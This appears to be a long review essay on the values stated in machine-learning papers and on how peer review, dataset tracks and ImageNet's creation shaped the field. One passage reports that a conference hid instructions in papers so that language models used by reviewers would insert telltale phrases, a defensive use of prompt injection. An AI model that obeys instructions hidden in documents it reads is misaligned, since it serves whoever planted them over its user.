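Performance was the most common value, appearing in 96% of the papers. Other common values were generalization (89%), building on earlier research (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons, although the coders were looking for them. Some sources give lower figures. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), for example, cites 87% for performance, a figure from an earlier version of the study. That version covered the same conferences and years, so the difference probably comes from how the team coded or grouped the values.

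Most of the papers (68%) did not mention a social need. Another 17% named one without explaining how the work would help to meet it, 11% gave some explanation, and 4% argued the connection as carefully as authors usually argue a technical point. Authors who mentioned practical uses mostly did so in the introduction and seldom came back to them. One paper discussed possible harm and one more mentioned it. The other 98, which included work on identifying people in images and on synthesising video, did not mention it.

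Birhane and colleagues also argue that the popular values, as researchers define them, favour people who are already powerful. Performance usually means the share of correct answers, with every test example counting equally, so a group with few examples in the data has little effect on the score. Researchers show generalization by testing on several datasets, but rarely explain why those datasets are the right ones. Only 15% of the papers that promoted efficiency also valued needing few resources. Many authors gave evidence that their more efficient method could handle bigger models or more data, but none gave evidence that it would help people with little computing power or reduce energy and hardware use.

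The finding about efficiency is the most persuasive of these because it rests on the reasons authors gave. It is still better evidence of their aims than of their work's effects. A faster algorithm helps both someone with one old computer and a company with a data centre, whatever its inventors intended. Reading papers can't show which of them gains more, because that depends on who adopts the algorithm and what else they need to run it.

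### Company ties

The same study recorded where each paper's authors worked and who paid for the research. "Big tech" in the table below means 15 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook.

| Tie to a company | 2008 and 2009 | 2018 and 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| An author at any company | 24% | 55% |
| An author at a big tech company | 13% | 47% |
| An author at, or funding from, any company | 45% | 79% |
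| An author at, or funding from, a big tech company | 21% | 66% |

By the later period, the share of papers with ties to universities had fallen to 81%, and almost as many papers had ties to companies. Four fifths of the papers with university authors came from institutions ranked in the top 50.

Birhane and colleagues say that companies' growing presence in the field is consistent with values that concentrate power, and they cite other writers for the stronger claim that companies cause researchers to hold such values. That claim is hard to believe for performance, because only four papers in the whole sample failed to promote it. At least nine in ten of the older papers must therefore have promoted it, when fewer than half had any company tie. Companies may have moved into a field where researchers already shared their priorities. They could still have influenced what counts as good performance,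 or how much computing power a researcher needs to achieve it, but the study doesn't compare the values in company papers with those in other papers.

### What dataset makers write down

In 2021, Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, Alex Hanna and Emily Denton studied papers that introduce datasets rather than methods. They collected about 500 computer-vision datasets and analysed the publications that introduced 114 of them, using a fixed set of questions and looking for recurring themes. They concluded that dataset makers put efficiency above care, universality above context, impartiality above positionality, and work on models above work on data.

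An invented example may make these preferences clearer. Suppose a team wants a dataset of kitchen photographs. It downloads 100,000 images and pays online workers a small sum per label. This is efficient, but a more careful team would ask permission from the people in the photographs and give the workers time to think about difficult cases. The team describes the result as a dataset of kitchens in general, although most of the pictures come from a few rich countries, so users lack the context they need to predict where a model trained on it is likely to fail. The team also treats each label as a fact that anyone would report, and doesn't say who the workers were. But people's backgrounds affect what they notice, which social researchers call positionality. A worker who has never cooked over charcoal, for example, may not recognise a kitchen that has no stove. Finally, the team devotes most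 of its paper to a neural network it trained on the pictures, and one paragraph to how it collected them.

A team might have taken great care and not written about it, perhaps because reviewers tend to give more credit for the neural network. But an omission matters more in a dataset's documentation than in a methods paper, because later users usually have only the documentation to go on. If it leaves out who labelled the pictures, they can't allow for the labellers' blind spots, however careful the makers were.

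The word "above" also implies a judgement. Care takes money and time, and a team that asked everyone's permission would probably collect far fewer photographs, which would leave some users worse off. Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton show which of these competing values dataset makers usually emphasised, but not how much size or convenience they should give up. The right amount is surely different for photographs of faces and photographs of mushrooms.

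### How a type of model can carry values

Dotan and Milli argue that researchers take a position on social questions even when they are only choosing between types of model, such as neural networks and decision trees. Deep learning needs a lot of data and computing power, so its wide adoption gives an advantage to people who have them. Researchers who call deep learning better because it is the most accurate when data and computing power are unlimited are treating those requirements as acceptable. Someone who objected to the requirements could reasonably rank the types differently.

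Machine-learning methods can conflict with several values. Expensive chips keep out people with little money and make them dependent on the companies that own or produce the chips. Training uses a great deal of energy, which harms the environment. Collecting data about people, such as their location or heart rate, reduces their privacy. Because it is hard to see how a neural network reaches an answer, choosing one for its accuracy often means giving up some ability to check its reasoning. A decision tree may get more cases wrong but lets a user follow each step.

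Even accuracy isn't neutral in their view, because people have to decide what information a model may use to achieve it. According to a report by the US Federal Trade Commission, a lender can't offer single people worse terms than married people, even if the data show that single people are less likely to repay. A model that left out marital status to comply with this rule might make slightly worse predictions.

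Dotan and Milli argue that when people describe the rise of deep learning simply as objective progress, they accept its side effects, such as concentrated power and wasted electricity, without deciding whether the accuracy is worth them. This argument applies even if researchers regret those side effects.

The argument then depends on what the side effects are, and these can change. Google and Facebook gave away software that made neural networks far easier to build, as Dotan and Milli note, and this let many more people take part. They partly anticipate this point with a comparison to golden rice, a crop genetically modified to prevent blindness from vitamin A deficiency. Critics say that even if the seed is cheap, farmers come to rely on Western companies for it and related products, when local vegetables might have met the same need. In the same way, a small laboratory that builds on a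 company's free software still relies on the company to maintain it. That seems right, but relying on a company in this way is less serious than being shut out altogether.

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI have proposed that papers report accuracy together with the computing power used to achieve it. Readers could then see whether a new method was better or had just used more computing power.

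### Counting values by computer

A hundred papers is a small sample, and the coders chose these papers for their influence. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) covers 226,600 abstracts published between 2013 and 2022 in 32 areas of computer science, using programs that recognise ten values from lists of words and phrases. To build the programs, the researchers read 100 abstracts to settle on the values, then labelled 1,032 sentences by hand.

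The programs did fairly well. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, depending on the value. A score of 1 means a program found every relevant sentence and flagged no others. On at least five of the ten values, they beat a large language model that had seen a few examples.

Performance, generalizability and novelty stood out in computer vision, and all three were also near the top of the hand-coded list. Researchers in operating systems and computer architecture emphasised efficiency and performance. Those in computational biology, human-computer interaction and the ethics of computing wrote more about openness, which here includes sharing and reproducibility, and less about novelty, efficiency and simplicity. The priorities of machine learning are therefore not shared by all computer scientists.

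That partly confirms the hand-coded results, but the confirmation isn't fully independent because Jiang and colleagues based their scheme on the earlier one. They also can't confirm the most striking hand-coded result, the lack of discussion of society, because they chose their ten values for being popular in abstracts and would have left out any value that nobody mentions. Two of the ten concern ethics and effects on society, but Jiang and colleagues don't report how often machine-learning abstracts mention them.

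Seven of the ten values became more common in AI abstracts over the decade. Jiang and colleagues suggest that authors had learned to state their values more clearly. AI researchers are unlikely to have come to care more about all seven at once.

### From what papers say to what people build

Most of the values in abstracts appeared in stock phrases. Under the coding rules, "propose a technique" counts as promoting novelty, though an author may use the phrase without meaning to stress novelty. Jiang and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from their data about full papers, let alone about what authors privately care about.

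Birhane and colleagues point out that authors write to persuade reviewers, so a paper shows what its authors believe the community values. If an author cares deeply about hospitals but leaves them out because they think reviewers will be bored, the omission is good evidence of a norm.

A paper's failure to discuss harm is harder to interpret than the values it states. Many of the 100 papers are theoretical, such as *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, and it isn't obvious what harm they should have discussed. Mathematicians who prove theorems about prime numbers don't usually mention society either. To show that machine-learning papers discuss harm unusually rarely, someone would have to code papers from other fields in the same way, preferably from an applied field such as civil engineering. The omission is more significant in the papers on synthetic video, because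 the dangers were already well known. The figures are also out of date in one respect, because NeurIPS began to require statements about broader impact in 2020, just after the last papers in the sample.

Highly cited papers aren't typical of machine-learning research. In 2019, 30% of all ICML papers and 35% of all NeurIPS papers had an author at a company, according to a count by Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed that Birhane and colleagues cite. Among the most cited papers of 2018 and 2019, the share was 55%. General methods also tend to be cited more, because thousands of people can use them, while a system designed for one hospital's records may interest only a few. A sample of highly cited papers will therefore tend to contain many appeals to generalization and few to social need.

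In a rough check described in the preprint's appendices, Birhane and colleagues trained simple programs on their hand-coded sentences and ran them on every NeurIPS and ICML paper from 2008 to 2020. The ranking of values was broadly similar to that in the 100 papers. They tell readers not to rely on this ranking, because most of the programs had F1 scores of about 0.5 or less. The programs for performance scored over 0.75, though, so it seems safe to say that ordinary papers promote performance too. It is still unclear whether ordinary papers also ignore harm, because the programs covered only values with at least 20 labelled sentences.

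Another approach is to look at what authors use their pages for instead of how they word their claims. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2024), in *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, counted the experimental results in the tables of the 50 most cited papers in computational linguistics for each year from 2014 to 2023. The number rose markedly. About three quarters of recent papers had between 100 and 300 results, and some had close to 1,000. The emphasis on measured performance must therefore be more than a habit of phrasing, since it also shows in how many experiments researchers run.

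Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis think this happened because computational linguists gave up on theories of language. A theory can be wrong in many ways, but a general-purpose model makes no claims about how language works, so it can be judged only by how well it performs. They consider the tables nearly worthless and want the field to stop competing on benchmarks. But a longer table may also mean that the authors compared their method with more baselines on more datasets, which makes it harder to pass off a lucky result as progress.

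None of these studies follows a paper to the systems that people built with it, and the few cases that can be traced by hand don't fit a simple pattern. The sample includes the paper that introduced PyTorch, Facebook's free software for building neural networks, which researchers now use for purposes as different as medical scans and surveillance. That paper mentions no social need and no possible harm. The one paper that does discuss harm, *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, also got the top grade for social need. It presents a program that writes convincing fake news articles, built to study how to defend against such programs. The best generators of fake articles were also the best at detecting them.

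## What peer review has counted as a contribution

Birhane and colleagues pointed out that authors write to persuade reviewers. A machine-learning conference typically sends each paper to three or four reviewers, many of whom have submitted papers of their own. A researcher who expects reviewers to ask for a higher benchmark score will choose a project that can produce one, perhaps a year before any reviewer sees the work.

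### The demand for a better score

Researchers widely believe that reviewers expect a new method to beat the state of the art. Nakkiran and Belkin (2022), in *Incentivizing Empirical Science in Machine Learning*, call such a gain "often essentially necessary" for acceptance, citing a 2018 paper by D. Sculley and colleagues. They add that the leading conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR had no subject area for experimental work that neither proves a theorem nor improves an application. The conferences also gave reviewers no guidance on judging such work, so reviewers tended to apply the standards they used for new methods.

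Conference organizers have made the same complaint. Vanschoren and Yeung, in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, wrote that state-of-the-art (SOTA) results on a handful of popular datasets help a paper get accepted, while tests on less familiar real-world data are harder to publish. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) addressed the problem in its reviewer guidelines, which Nakkiran and Belkin quote: "SOTA results are neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution". The ACL probably included this warning because some reviewers were judging papers by whether they reported SOTA results.

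All of these accounts come from insiders who know the system well, but none of them counted how many reviews asked for a better score or how many papers were rejected for lacking one.

Reviewers also look for novelty, which is harder to judge than a score. In 2022 and 2023, ICLR asked them to rate technical and empirical novelty separately, so that a paper with a familiar method and surprising results could get credit for the results. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, used these ratings to test whether language models can judge novelty. They started with 6,410 papers and dropped every one whose ratings differed by more than a point, leaving 3,535. The 45% they dropped include papers whose reviewers agreed that one kind of novelty was much greater than the other, so this figure overstates the disagreement among reviewers. Still, the difficulty of judging novelty might lead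 busy reviewers to prefer scores.

### A famous paper with no claim to better pictures

In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues submitted a paper to NeurIPS about generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of two neural networks, one that generates images and one that is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The networks are trained against each other, and both improve until the generated images are hard to tell from real ones.

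In "Generative Adversarial Nets", Goodfellow and colleagues did not claim that their images were better than those from existing methods, but offered them as a sign of the framework's potential. According to Lotfi and colleagues, one reviewer thought the paper might "not yet be quite strong enough" for the conference. NeurIPS accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that the paper's value lay in the framework itself, which the reviewing system couldn't easily measure.

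Reviewers accepted "Generative Adversarial Nets" even though it didn't claim a better result, which counts against the idea that a paper had to claim one. But one of its tables did give the new method the best score on MNIST, 225 against 214 for the next best, based on a rough estimate of the probability each model assigned to the test images. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that this estimate was unreliable, but a reviewer looking for an improvement could have counted the score as one. We also can't tell from this case how many comparable papers reviewers rejected.

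### When two committees judged the same papers

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the same conference's 2014 programme, tested how much its decisions depended on luck by sending 166 submissions to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on 43 of them, or 26%. Each committee accepted fewer than a quarter of the papers, and at that rate two committees choosing at random would have disagreed on only about 35%. More than half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other.

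NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and each again rejected about half of what the other accepted. Decisions had become no less consistent, which is somewhat reassuring because the conference had grown enormously.

In 2021 Cortes and Lawrence also checked how often other researchers had cited the papers from 2014. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores did not correlate with later citations. Among rejected papers that came out elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to get more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

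Reviewers who disagree this much can't be enforcing any norm very strictly. A norm can still influence research, though, because authors respond to whatever they think will improve their chances of acceptance. They would have good reason to seek a state-of-the-art score even if it persuaded only one doubtful reviewer in ten.

### Four habits that reviewers may encourage

A paper's appearance can also sway reviewers. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) describe four bad habits they suspected were spreading. They took many of their examples from their own papers and those of established researchers, because students would have had less opportunity to reply to criticism.

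One habit is to present speculation as explanation. Batch normalization, a popular technique, rescales the signals inside a neural network to make training easier. The researchers who introduced it wrote that it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", meaning changes during training in the signals that each layer receives, but their paper didn't explain how to measure the shift. Later work suggested that the explanation was wrong, but by then other researchers were repeating it as a well-known fact.

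Another problem is failing to find out what caused an improvement. Authors may change five things about a model and report only the total gain, although one change produced nearly all of it. An ablation study, in which researchers remove the changes one at a time, would show which one mattered. Authors who skip this step do less work but can seem to have done more, because they present five improvements instead of one. Re-testing showed that some published gains came from better tuning.

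Lipton and Steinhardt call the third habit "mathiness", the use of mathematics to impress readers rather than clarify. When Lipton was a new doctoral student, an experienced colleague told him a paper needed more equations, because reviewers take them as a sign of depth. The paper on Adam, a widely used training algorithm, included a theorem about a class of problems simpler than training neural networks. The proof later turned out to be wrong, but Adam kept working well, so the theorem can't have been the reason to use it.

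The fourth is misleading language, which McDermott had complained about in 1976. "Reading comprehension," for example, came to mean predicting the right answers on particular datasets, which can be much easier than the name suggests. Researchers who examined one such dataset, made from news stories, found that a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions. Only 2% required several sentences, and the rest were ambiguous or contained errors.

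Lipton and Steinhardt think reviewing is partly to blame for flawed papers. The field was growing so fast that many reviewers were beginners, who may be more likely to demand a new architecture or be impressed by an irrelevant theorem. Experienced reviewers had too many papers and could resort to a checklist. Reviewers may also feel they have to accept a flawed paper with strong results, since its authors can submit it unchanged to the next conference. Journalists and investors add to the pressure on researchers, especially to give their methods human-sounding names.

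"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" suggests that reviewers ask whether they would have accepted a paper if its authors had done a worse job. Suppose one team reports a simple idea that improves a score and two others that failed, while another team combines all three ideas and reports the same gain. Readers learn more from the first team's paper, but it looks less impressive.

Some early readers objected that lower standards might speed up research. Their example was the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, which introduced several new techniques without an ablation study. Some of the techniques later proved unnecessary, but the result was so important, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting for a more thorough paper might not have been worthwhile. Lipton and Steinhardt accept this example but reply that the extra checks usually take only a few days.

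They did not count how often the four habits occurred, and admitted that they were only speculating about a trend, so it's hard to measure what has changed since. The best recent evidence is also testimony. In *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) describes a "complexity premium", in which reviewers treat large models and intricate theory as more serious than a simple test of one idea. This suggests that mathiness, or at least the reward for it, persists. Diaz-Rodriguez also says that researchers still struggle to tell which change produced a gain when they make several at once.

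Ablation studies, however, seem to have become common, so the field has partly adopted the remedy that Lipton and Steinhardt recommended. Diaz-Rodriguez complains that reviewers now expect extensive ones, which favours laboratories with many computers. For laboratories with fewer computers, these studies are another expense.

Machine-learning papers still use loaded language. A 2025 ICML paper, for example, argued that benchmarks for "theory of mind" in language models, meaning the ability to work out what other people think, are broken. It is harder to tell whether authors still present speculation as explanation. Diaz-Rodriguez urges them to state what they would expect to see if an idea were right and where it might fail, which suggests that most don't already do so.

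### Why data work earned less credit

Research papers also help people get jobs, and in machine learning the papers that help most have usually been about models. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues studied what this does to systems that affect people's health, money or safety in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021). Between May and July 2020, they interviewed 53 people who build such systems, for about 75 minutes each. Twenty-three worked in or on India, 16 on the United States and 14 on countries in East and West Africa. Over half were at startups, and the most common field was health.

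The title comes from an interviewee who worked on healthcare in India. Many others agreed that models brought citations and career advancement, while data work (collecting, labelling, cleaning and documenting data) was slow and hard to see. Their courses had prepared them badly for data work, because students practise on small, clean datasets made by others. Yet 74% of the interviewees had to collect data from scratch.

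Sambasivan and colleagues looked for "data cascades", in which an early problem with data causes a series of later ones. For example, a team might train a model on spotless images to detect eye disease, then find, perhaps after years of work, that specks of dust make it fail in a clinic. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. The table shows the four main kinds.

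| Source of the trouble | Interviewees affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A changeable physical world | 54.7% | Weather moved the cameras that a system used to spot traffic violations |
| Too little knowledge of the subject | 43.4% | A model predicted where poachers would strike from records that lacked most attacks |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | Field workers left a GPS app recording every hour instead of every five minutes |
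| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | A team lost four months of medical robotics data after collaborators changed its format |

Some teams avoided these problems with ordinary care. Two people who collected data in a Nordic ocean wrote a plan beforehand and took detailed notes. When something later looked wrong with the data, a note of when the team had stopped for lunch helped them find the cause and save a large part of the dataset.

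The interviews are good evidence that data problems were common and that people saw little reward in preventing them, but weaker evidence that the field's norms caused the problems. Sambasivan and colleagues found participants partly through personal contacts, relied on participants' memories, and had no comparison group whose employers rewarded data work. Poverty also explains some of the problems. A community health worker in India told one founder that the pay was 3,000 rupees a month regardless of data quality. Conflicting rewards affected 8 of the 14 people working on African countries, but only 2 of the 16 working on the United States. So large a gap in that direction would be surprising if publishing norms were the main cause, although the groups are small.

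Since then, teams have also had to worry about data that models produce. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) extends this kind of interview research to synthetic training data and to labels and judgements from other models. It cites earlier interviews with ten dataset specialists at one organisation, who considered quality a priority but had no shared definition of it and often checked it informally.

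### A separate track for datasets

Researchers who made datasets complained that reviewers saw too little science in them. In 2020 Anna Rogers, who helped write the ACL's advice on state-of-the-art results, quoted a review that dismissed a paper as mostly a description of a collection of texts. According to Vanschoren and Yeung, NeurIPS had recently accepted fewer than five papers a year that focused on new datasets, and about ten that systematically compared algorithms across many datasets.

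They blamed this partly on the rules. NeurIPS reviewers normally don't know who wrote a paper, but it is often impossible to hide who made a dataset. The usual guidelines were designed for algorithms and didn't cover how the authors had collected their data or whether it would stay available. NeurIPS told authors that its main reviewing process focused on algorithmic advances, analysis and applications.

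In 2021, NeurIPS opened the Datasets and Benchmarks track, which had its own criteria and allowed reviewers to know the authors' names. Authors had to explain how they had collected the data, how others could use it responsibly and who would maintain it. Vanschoren and Yeung report in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* that the track received 484 papers in its first year and accepted 174. About 80% of the accepted papers introduced a dataset, either alone or with a benchmark.

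When NeurIPS changed its rules and created a track for dataset papers, the number of these papers at the conference rose from a handful to more than a hundred. This change is the closest thing to an experiment on the effects of reviewers' standards. But the deadlines were in June and August of the year NeurIPS announced the track, too soon for most teams to have planned and collected a dataset in response. The first year's increase mainly shows that people were already making datasets and that the new rules gave them credit at a leading conference. Some of the papers would otherwise have appeared elsewhere.

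The track's later growth is better evidence that it also encouraged new work. It had 1,820 submissions in 2024, nearly four times as many as in 2021, while submissions to the main conference grew by about 70%. Some of the track's growth must have come from the spread of language models, which people needed new ways to test. Its papers also gained status. They appeared in separate proceedings in 2021 but, according to NeurIPS's *Datasets and Benchmarks* page, joined the main proceedings in 2022.

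NeurIPS renamed the track Evaluations & Datasets in 2026 and widened it to include studies of how researchers test AI systems. Papers need not introduce a model or "beat a baseline", and negative results are welcome. Authors who submit a dataset must now explain what claims it can support and how to assess models built with it. A large dataset released without an explanation of what problem it addresses may fall outside the track.

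The technical rules are stricter too. NeurIPS now hides authors' names by default but makes exceptions for datasets that would reveal them. Authors must host their data where it will remain available, provide a sample if it exceeds 4 gigabytes, and describe it in a standard machine-readable format called Croissant. The description must include fields on responsible use. According to *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026), the organisers will flag submissions that leave these fields out. At least in this track, a dataset's documentation has become part of what reviewers judge.

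Sambasivan and colleagues had complained that conferences relegated datasets to tracks outside the mainstream, and the new track is also separate from the main conference. It may even let reviewers in the main conference go on ignoring data. But the old arrangement had produced fewer than five dataset papers a year, and it's hard to see how the new one could be worse for people who make datasets.

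### Replications and failed ideas

Repeating a published experiment produces no new method and usually no better score. In 2018 Joelle Pineau started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which invited researchers to choose a paper, try to reproduce its results and report what happened. It became popular with teachers, and the University of Amsterdam built a course around it. But the organisers found they also had to give experienced researchers a reason to take part.

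The organizers of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge found more prestigious places to publish its reports. The reports first appeared in ReScience, a journal for replications, and from 2023 in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), whose reviewers ask whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some readers would be interested. In 2026 the challenge became an official NeurIPS track. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* promises to value a careful failure to reproduce a result as highly as a success. TMLR must first accept a paper, and the track's committee then checks that it is suitable. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the arrangement as an experiment.

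In 2025, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues proposed something more confrontational, a "Refutations and Critiques" track at the leading conferences. They argue that conferences publishing thousands of papers a year will inevitably publish mistakes, and should provide an equally visible place to correct them. Such a track could attract people who want to make their names by attacking somebody famous, so it would need especially careful reviewers. But without the track, a mistaken paper keeps its prestige, and the correction may appear somewhere few people look.

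Nakkiran and Belkin want conferences to create a subject area, with a best-paper award, for experiments that try to explain how learning systems behave but don't improve them. They suggest counting an experiment as surprising if a reasonable fraction of experts, closer to 20% than 99%, would have predicted the wrong result. A reviewer can also imagine telling experts the opposite of the finding. If most would have believed either version, the paper has settled an open question and deserves publication. This test is helpful for negative results, which often seem obvious once reported.

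These changes mostly affect where people can publish. It is too early to tell whether they will lead more researchers to check each other's work, because the first papers in the official reproducibility track are for the December 2026 NeurIPS meeting.

### What happened when conferences invited opinions

In 2018 Lipton and Steinhardt wanted conferences to publish critical writing, because an experiment can't settle whether a problem is worth studying. NeurIPS and ICML now both have tracks for position papers, which argue for a view. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2026) examined 191 of the submissions, both accepted and rejected. A language model classified each paper's main claim by majority vote over three readings.

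The model classified 143 of the papers, or 74.9%, as "reformist", meaning that they proposed to adjust something the field already does, such as a benchmark. Only 33 proposed a direction that researchers weren't yet pursuing. The others described the field or made predictions. A person who classified the papers without seeing the model's answers chose the same category 81% of the time, so reformist papers probably are a large majority.

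Yang and colleagues suggest several incentives that could favour critiques over proposals for new research in position-paper tracks. A reviewer can check the claim that a benchmark is faulty, but can only guess whether the field should spend ten years on something new. Critics can also provide measurements, which the field respects, while nobody can measure a line of research that doesn't exist yet. Hiring committees may regard a bold proposal as speculation, whereas a finished critique looks good on a CV. The tracks' criteria don't explain what rigour would mean for such a proposal, and newcomers learn what a position paper is from the ones they see.

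These explanations are plausible, but the data don't show reviewers preferring critiques. After adjustment for the conferences' different scales, proposals for new directions averaged 6.29 out of 10 and reformist papers 6.24. If reviewers caused the imbalance, it must be because authors expected a preference that these scores don't show. Authors can also withdraw rejected papers from public view, so the full set of scores might look different.

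The classification has another weakness. Yang and colleagues compare the tracks with famous papers that changed the field's direction, such as the one that introduced the transformer. Under their rules, none of these papers counts as proposing a new direction, because they mostly describe a method or improve an existing one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and put more weight on another difference. The famous papers usually gave other researchers something new to use or test, whereas only three of the 191 papers in the tracks released a dataset.

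They would have authors state what kind of claim they are making and what observation would undermine it, which only one of the 191 papers did. They would also give reviewers separate criteria for critiques and proposals, and openly ask for more proposals. They consider the objection that criticism has to come first, because people need to see what is wrong before they look for an alternative. That seems partly right, and a track in its early years may simply be working through a backlog of complaints.

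### Too many papers, some of them by machines

These reforms depend on people having time to read carefully. NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and accepted 2,344, according to Analytics India Magazine. In 2025 it received 21,575 for the main track alone and accepted 5,290. Conferences now often require authors to review in return, which provides enough reviewers but doesn't ensure that they are experienced or interested.

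Many reviewers use language models. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that models had written or substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several recent AI conferences. *Nature* reported in November 2025 that Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, had examined about 76,000 reviews for ICLR's 2026 meeting and judged 21% of them to be entirely AI-written. It judged about 1% of the papers to be entirely AI-written. Detectors make mistakes, and Pangram benefits from alarming results, but the problem is not small unless its figures are very far off.

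AI systems can also write papers that reviewers rate well. In 2025 Sakana AI submitted three papers written entirely by its system to an ICLR workshop, with the organisers' consent. One scored high enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it as planned. The workshop was for negative results, and the paper reported that a training method had failed to help. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than main conferences do, but AI systems have improved a great deal since then.

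Conferences have begun to respond to the use of language models in writing and reviewing papers. ICML 2026 banned some of its reviewers from using language models and let others use them in limited ways. To catch people who broke the ban, it hid instructions in the papers that would make a model insert particular phrases into a review. It then rejected about 500 papers that the offenders had written or co-written. NeurIPS ran an experiment in 2026 on how reviewers use language models and how this affects their reviews. One of its workshops, *[CFP] AI-Native Academia @ NeurIPS 2026*, has invited the programme chairs of five conferences to discuss how to redesign those conferences. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limits each author to five submissions for 2027 because, according to its programme committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), AI has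 made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

Because so few reviewers read carefully, it is practical to ask papers for a visible gain. A reviewer can check a table in a minute, and the same number counts equally for an unknown student and a famous professor. In the two-committee experiments, reviewers often disagreed about which papers were good, so a rule that relies less on their taste might also be fairer.

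But researchers complained of this demand during the same years in which the committees disagreed so often, so it evidently didn't make decisions consistent, though they might have been even less consistent without it. The demand is also easy only for reviewers, because authors have to pay for the experiments. An unknown student whose results would be judged fairly may not be able to afford the experiments needed to produce them.

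AI further weakens the case for using small gains as a filter. A filter is useful when passing it takes some skill, and a small gain is much less impressive when software can try hundreds of small changes overnight and write up the best one. AI will also make replications and critiques easier to produce, but reviewers have never been able to judge those by a single number.

Reviewers' demand for higher scores does the most harm to work that was never meant to raise a score, such as a dataset or a failed replication. Nakkiran and Belkin recommend that reviewers judge a paper only on its claims. Authors who say their method is better would still have to show a gain, but reviewers would have no reason to ask anyone else for one.

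## How ImageNet was made and what its history shows

ImageNet is probably the most influential dataset in machine learning, with more than 14 million photographs in about 21,800 categories. Fei-Fei Li started it as a junior professor at Princeton, where senior colleagues advised against it as too ambitious for someone at that stage. Reviewers rejected her applications for federal funding, and one commented that the proposal's only redeeming feature was that she was a woman. Denton, Hanna, Amironesei, Smart and Nicole (2021) tell this story in *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets*, a critical history of ImageNet.

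At the time, most computer-vision researchers used small datasets and hand-designed image features. Li had worked on methods that learn from a few examples, and later explained that online pictures had been scarce and digital cameras expensive. ImageNet counts against the view that a field's norms decide which datasets exist, because it was made despite those norms. It also gives some support to the claim that norms prevent datasets from being made, since most people who get such advice and reviews presumably drop the idea. However, the story comes from accounts given after ImageNet had succeeded, and funders in every field turn down ambitious proposals from junior professors.

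### From a dictionary to a dataset

Li's team first had to decide what to collect pictures of. The leading benchmark of the day, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories. Li wanted to "map out the entire world of objects", so the team took its categories from WordNet, a database from the 1980s that groups English words into concepts and arranges the concepts in a hierarchy. In WordNet, a husky is a kind of working dog, which is a kind of dog. The linguist Christiane Fellbaum had told Li about an abandoned plan to find one picture for every WordNet concept.

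The team took its categories from WordNet instead of letting people name what they saw. In an existing online game, two players tried to type the same word for a picture. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), who announced the dataset in *ImageNet*, point out that players mostly typed general words such as "bird", seldom "sparrow", and that nobody could tell whether "bank" meant a riverside or a business. Using WordNet solved both problems and spared the team from inventing thousands of categories.

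However, WordNet's compilers had collected nouns because people use them, whether or not a photograph can show what they mean. ImageNet therefore acquired categories such as "hobbyist" and "job candidate", as well as slurs. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), three of whom helped make ImageNet, later explained in *Towards Fairer Datasets* that the team had deleted every concept whose definition carried a warning such as "offensive" or "derogatory", but that many offensive concepts had no warning.

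The team then collected pictures by entering each concept's synonyms into several search engines, in English and in other languages, including Chinese and Spanish. Where it helped, the team added the parent category, searching for "whippet dog" as well as "whippet". This produced an average of more than 10,000 candidates per concept. Researchers who study faces often photograph volunteers, whom they can ask for consent, but no laboratory could have taken the millions of photographs ImageNet needed. Other vision researchers were already taking pictures from the web without asking the people in them, and 80 Million Tiny Images had used WordNet's nouns as search terms.

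Deng and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of image search results were correct, so people had to check the pictures. The team first planned to hire undergraduates. In the slides for a talk, *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, Li (2010) shows the calculation that ended that plan. With 40,000 concepts, 10,000 candidate pictures for each and three people checking every picture, the team needed 1.2 billion checks, which would take 19 years at two checks a second.

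The 19-year estimate assumes one person working around the clock. That is about 167,000 hours, which a hundred students working full-time could finish in roughly a year if they could keep up the same speed. The main obstacle was finding and paying that many students, and Hanna and colleagues likewise report that the team dropped them because of the cost.

The team also considered having a program sort the pictures first, so that people would have less to check. It decided against this because the labels could then be only as good as the programs of the time, and Li wanted a "gold standard" set by people. This was a sound technical reason, since a benchmark labeled by a program would give later programs higher scores for repeating that program's mistakes.

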